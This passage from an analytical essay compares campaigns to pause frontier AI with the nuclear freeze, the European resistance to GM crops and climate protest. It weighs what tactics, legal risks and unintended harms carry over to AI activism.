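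The zero option shows how both accounts can be partly right, since protesters supplied the idea but it became a treaty only under a new Soviet leader. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. Richard Burt of the State Department told a peace activist that the idea came from "your banners", according to History News Network. But Peterson writes that Richard Perle, the official who pushed for the plan, wanted the Soviet Union to refuse so that the United States would win a propaganda battle. Gorbachev later accepted much the same terms, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating these missiles.

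Other historians are divided too. In an extract published by Macmillan, Bradford Martin writes that the freeze campaign won no concrete policy but pushed the administration towards arms talks. Thangam reviews a history that gives activists more credit, and rates its evidence as anything from solid to circumstantial. Martin's view fits the record best. If it is right, a mass movement against AI could make negotiations attractive to an American president, but a Chinese leader would still have to want them too. An agreement also might not last. The Korea Times' *Scrap nukes before our luck runs out* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

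Lovely is more optimistic, and writes in *"Sam Altman Would Hate It"* that studying the freeze helped convince him that stopping AI is "eminently achievable". He admires the freeze campaign's simple demand, its insistence that both superpowers stop, and its coalition, which stretched from Catholic bishops to retired admirals. He also has a stake in the comparison. He discloses in *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!* that he sits on the board of Irreplaceable and gives it his royalties. Irreplaceable organised the October walkout to "freeze" AI.

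Irreplaceable borrowed Forsberg's word but used it less precisely. She named three activities for both governments to stop, whereas protesters at the walkout wanted different things in different cities. The treaty that Stop the AI Race asked Trump and Xi for is closer to her proposal.

No AI group appears to have copied the nuclear freeze campaign's local referendums, which may be the easiest part of that campaign to repeat. A town vote on an AI treaty would have no legal force, but it would show whether the support found in polls would last through an opposing campaign. It would also give volunteers a reason to knock on doors and give a member of Congress a result from their own district.

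### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

European opponents of GM crops got much closer to what they wanted. Few Europeans were interested in the technology before 1996. That March the first GM crops arrived, and the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Shoppers learned from the disease, which was unrelated to genetic modification, to distrust officials who told them their food was safe. The following February, scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

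Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM ingredients outside supermarkets. The British chain Iceland removed them from its own products in 1998, and the other major chains followed within about a year. Other activists, often in secret, destroyed trial crops to make experiments too expensive to run. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of the activists did better in court than Wynd Kaufmyn did. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists who had cut down GM maize and argued that they were protecting nearby land from its pollen.

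The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed a moratorium. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and they had enough votes to do so. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules, but by then the stricter EU rules were in force. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

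Charlie Harrison studied these protests in 2023 to learn whether similar ones could persuade the United States to pause AI on its own. He surveyed six historians and spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature about GM crops, but only about ten on applying the lessons of protest research to AI. He had also joined AI protests. He concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to win soon.

Harrison's most encouraging finding for AI activists is that small protests can be enough. He found no demonstration against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. But the anti-GM campaigners had allies in power, including Green parties in several governments, while he could not identify a politician who clearly supported an AI pause. Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Alex Sobel have since introduced bills that would pause AI development or ban superintelligence, though none of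 them is a minister or leads a party in government.

Another of his reasons for optimism no longer holds. He thought biotechnology companies had probably lobbied harder in the 1990s than AI companies were lobbying in 2023. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future, the fund that opposes most AI regulation, raised almost as much for the 2026 elections alone.

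Harrison also advised protesters to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives gambling with everyone's future. Anger brings people to protests, and opponents of GM crops directed theirs at the seed company Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". This advice has looked riskier since the attack on Sam Altman's home. Activists can follow it more safely by directing their anger at a company's decisions rather than the people who work there.

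### Climate protest since 2018

Greta Thunberg was 15 when she began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. Thirteen months later, organisers counted about four million people at climate strikes around the world on a single day. No AI protest has come near that size, and few campaigns of any kind have grown so fast.

Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in London for 11 days in April 2019, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. In June Britain passed a law committing it to net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, while Extinction Rebellion wanted it to do so by 2025. The protests may have made the law easier to pass, but the government had asked its advisers about a tougher target in October 2018, about two weeks before the group launched publicly. The protests' effect on public attention is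 clearer, since by June about a quarter of Britons told YouGov that the environment was one of the country's three most important issues, a record at the time.

Just Stop Oil, which began in 2022, demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. Its supporters threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting and disrupted the M25 motorway in the protest that may have helped Friends of the Earth. The Labour Party adopted a policy of issuing no new licences and won the 2024 election. In March 2025, Just Stop Oil declared victory and said it would stop protesting. Labour had other reasons for the policy, so Just Stop Oil's claim of victory has much the same weakness as PauseAI UK's claim about Gemini 3 Pro.

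Parliament also increased the legal risks of protest. A 2022 law set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance. The Public Order Act 2023 made "locking on" an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. Locking on includes attaching oneself or an object to a building in a way that could cause serious disruption. In July 2024 a judge jailed Roger Hallam, a co-founder of both Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, for five years for conspiring to block the M25. The Court of Appeal later reduced his sentence to four years.

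These laws now apply to British AI activists too. Kaufmyn received 14 days for chaining a door in San Francisco, but somebody who did the same at Google DeepMind could face months in prison. This gives PauseAI UK a practical reason to keep its protests lawful, whatever the ethics of blockades.

### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Nuclear freeze | GM crops in Europe | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
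| Visible harm or site | Hiroshima; missile bases | Trial fields and shops; no proven harm to eaters | Floods and heat; oil terminals | Hacking by AI agents; offices and data centres |
| Product consumers can refuse | None | Food | Some, such as flights | Chatbots, but not the training of models |
| Experts | Agreed on the horror of nuclear war, divided over policy | Mostly thought the crops safe | Agree on the cause | Divided over the danger |
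| Who has to stop | Two governments | A few seed companies | Thousands of companies and most households | A few AI companies |
| Rival state | Soviet Union | None that mattered for security | Many countries, each tempted to leave the cuts to others | China |
| Time available | Unknown; war was possible any day | Years | Decades | Unknown; many activists fear only a few years |

The supermarket campaign is the hardest success to repeat. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM ingredients, so shops could drop them at little cost. AI is useful to the people who buy it, and a laboratory can train a model with investors' money before any customer sees it. In 2023, Harrison doubted that boycotts would stop AI companies, because they were losing money and weren't training models for short-term profit. Companies now have more revenue to lose. Lovely reports that Anthropic's has grown faster than that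 of any other company of its size. A boycott such as QuitGPT might therefore win a change in policy, but it wouldn't threaten a training run unless businesses joined.

Opponents of GM crops also benefited because companies needed permission to sell a new crop, so five European governments could block it by withholding their approval. AI companies can train a larger model without permission, so activists need a majority to pass a new law. PauseAI's proposed agency would change this by requiring approval for large training runs. For now, the closest equivalent to the European veto is a local council's power to refuse a data centre.

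Having few targets makes the AI campaign easier than the climate one. Cutting emissions means changing how almost everyone travels, heats their home and eats, whereas a halt to frontier training would directly affect a few companies. Their chief executives largely decide by themselves whether to release a model, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* observes. Activists therefore know whom to address, but unlike Reagan, these executives don't have to face voters.

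The European precedent is least useful for answering the argument about China. Europe could refuse GM crops alone because American maize did not threaten its security. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a column by a former nuclear war planner, argues that weapons-grade material is much easier to monitor than software, which people can copy. The columnist supports negotiating limits on computing power and military uses but opposes letting America "freeze frontier development while China scales". Forsberg's movement faced the same objection and answered it by asking both sides to stop, as most AI groups now do.

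The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* is more pessimistic about treaties. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. Those figures could also be seen as a success, because President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. But although the world has survived four additional nuclear powers, an AI treaty would have to be more effective, because if the activists are right about superintelligence, the world might not survive a single developer who evaded it.

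The earlier campaigns are more encouraging about how quickly policy can change. European policy on GM crops changed within about three years of the first shipments, after a shock had made people receptive. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a comparable shock, but AI activists don't yet have anything like the network of shops, farmers' groups and Green ministers that turned alarm about food into policy.

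### When a successful campaign does harm

Many scientists think the campaign against GM crops should have failed. The scientific consensus is that approved GM foods are as safe as ordinary ones. Opposition contributed to delays in Golden Rice, a GM variety meant to prevent the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills children, though early versions also had technical problems. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade's delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India. They assumed that farmers would have grown the rice and families would have eaten it.

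Critics say the same about nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, after decades of protest and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal had replaced much of the electricity from the reactors already closed, and that the added air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. These deaths were harder for protesters to picture than a meltdown because nobody could identify which people had died from the closures. A halt to AI could also have victims nobody could identify, such as patients whose treatment was never discovered.

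When a reader raised this objection to his study, Harrison agreed that Europe had regulated GM crops too strictly, but replied that AI protesters differ from opponents of GM crops because many AI researchers are protesting too. He thought a better comparison was the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded to warn about the atomic bombs their project had built. His answer is good but incomplete. Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon have inside knowledge of the technology, and few plant scientists campaigned against GM crops. But other AI researchers disagree with them, and expertise in building AI doesn't make anyone an expert on the downsides of a long pause.

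Activists can also reply that a government can lift a mistaken ban, whereas nobody can undo extinction. But governments may be slow to lift a ban even when the evidence allows it. More than a decade after the EU's moratorium on GM crops ended, over half of its member states used a new law to stop farmers from growing them.

PauseAI's proposal would avoid some of this harm because it would restrict only powerful general systems and exempt narrow AI. European law, by contrast, covers GM plants because of how scientists made them, even if the new trait is harmless or useful.
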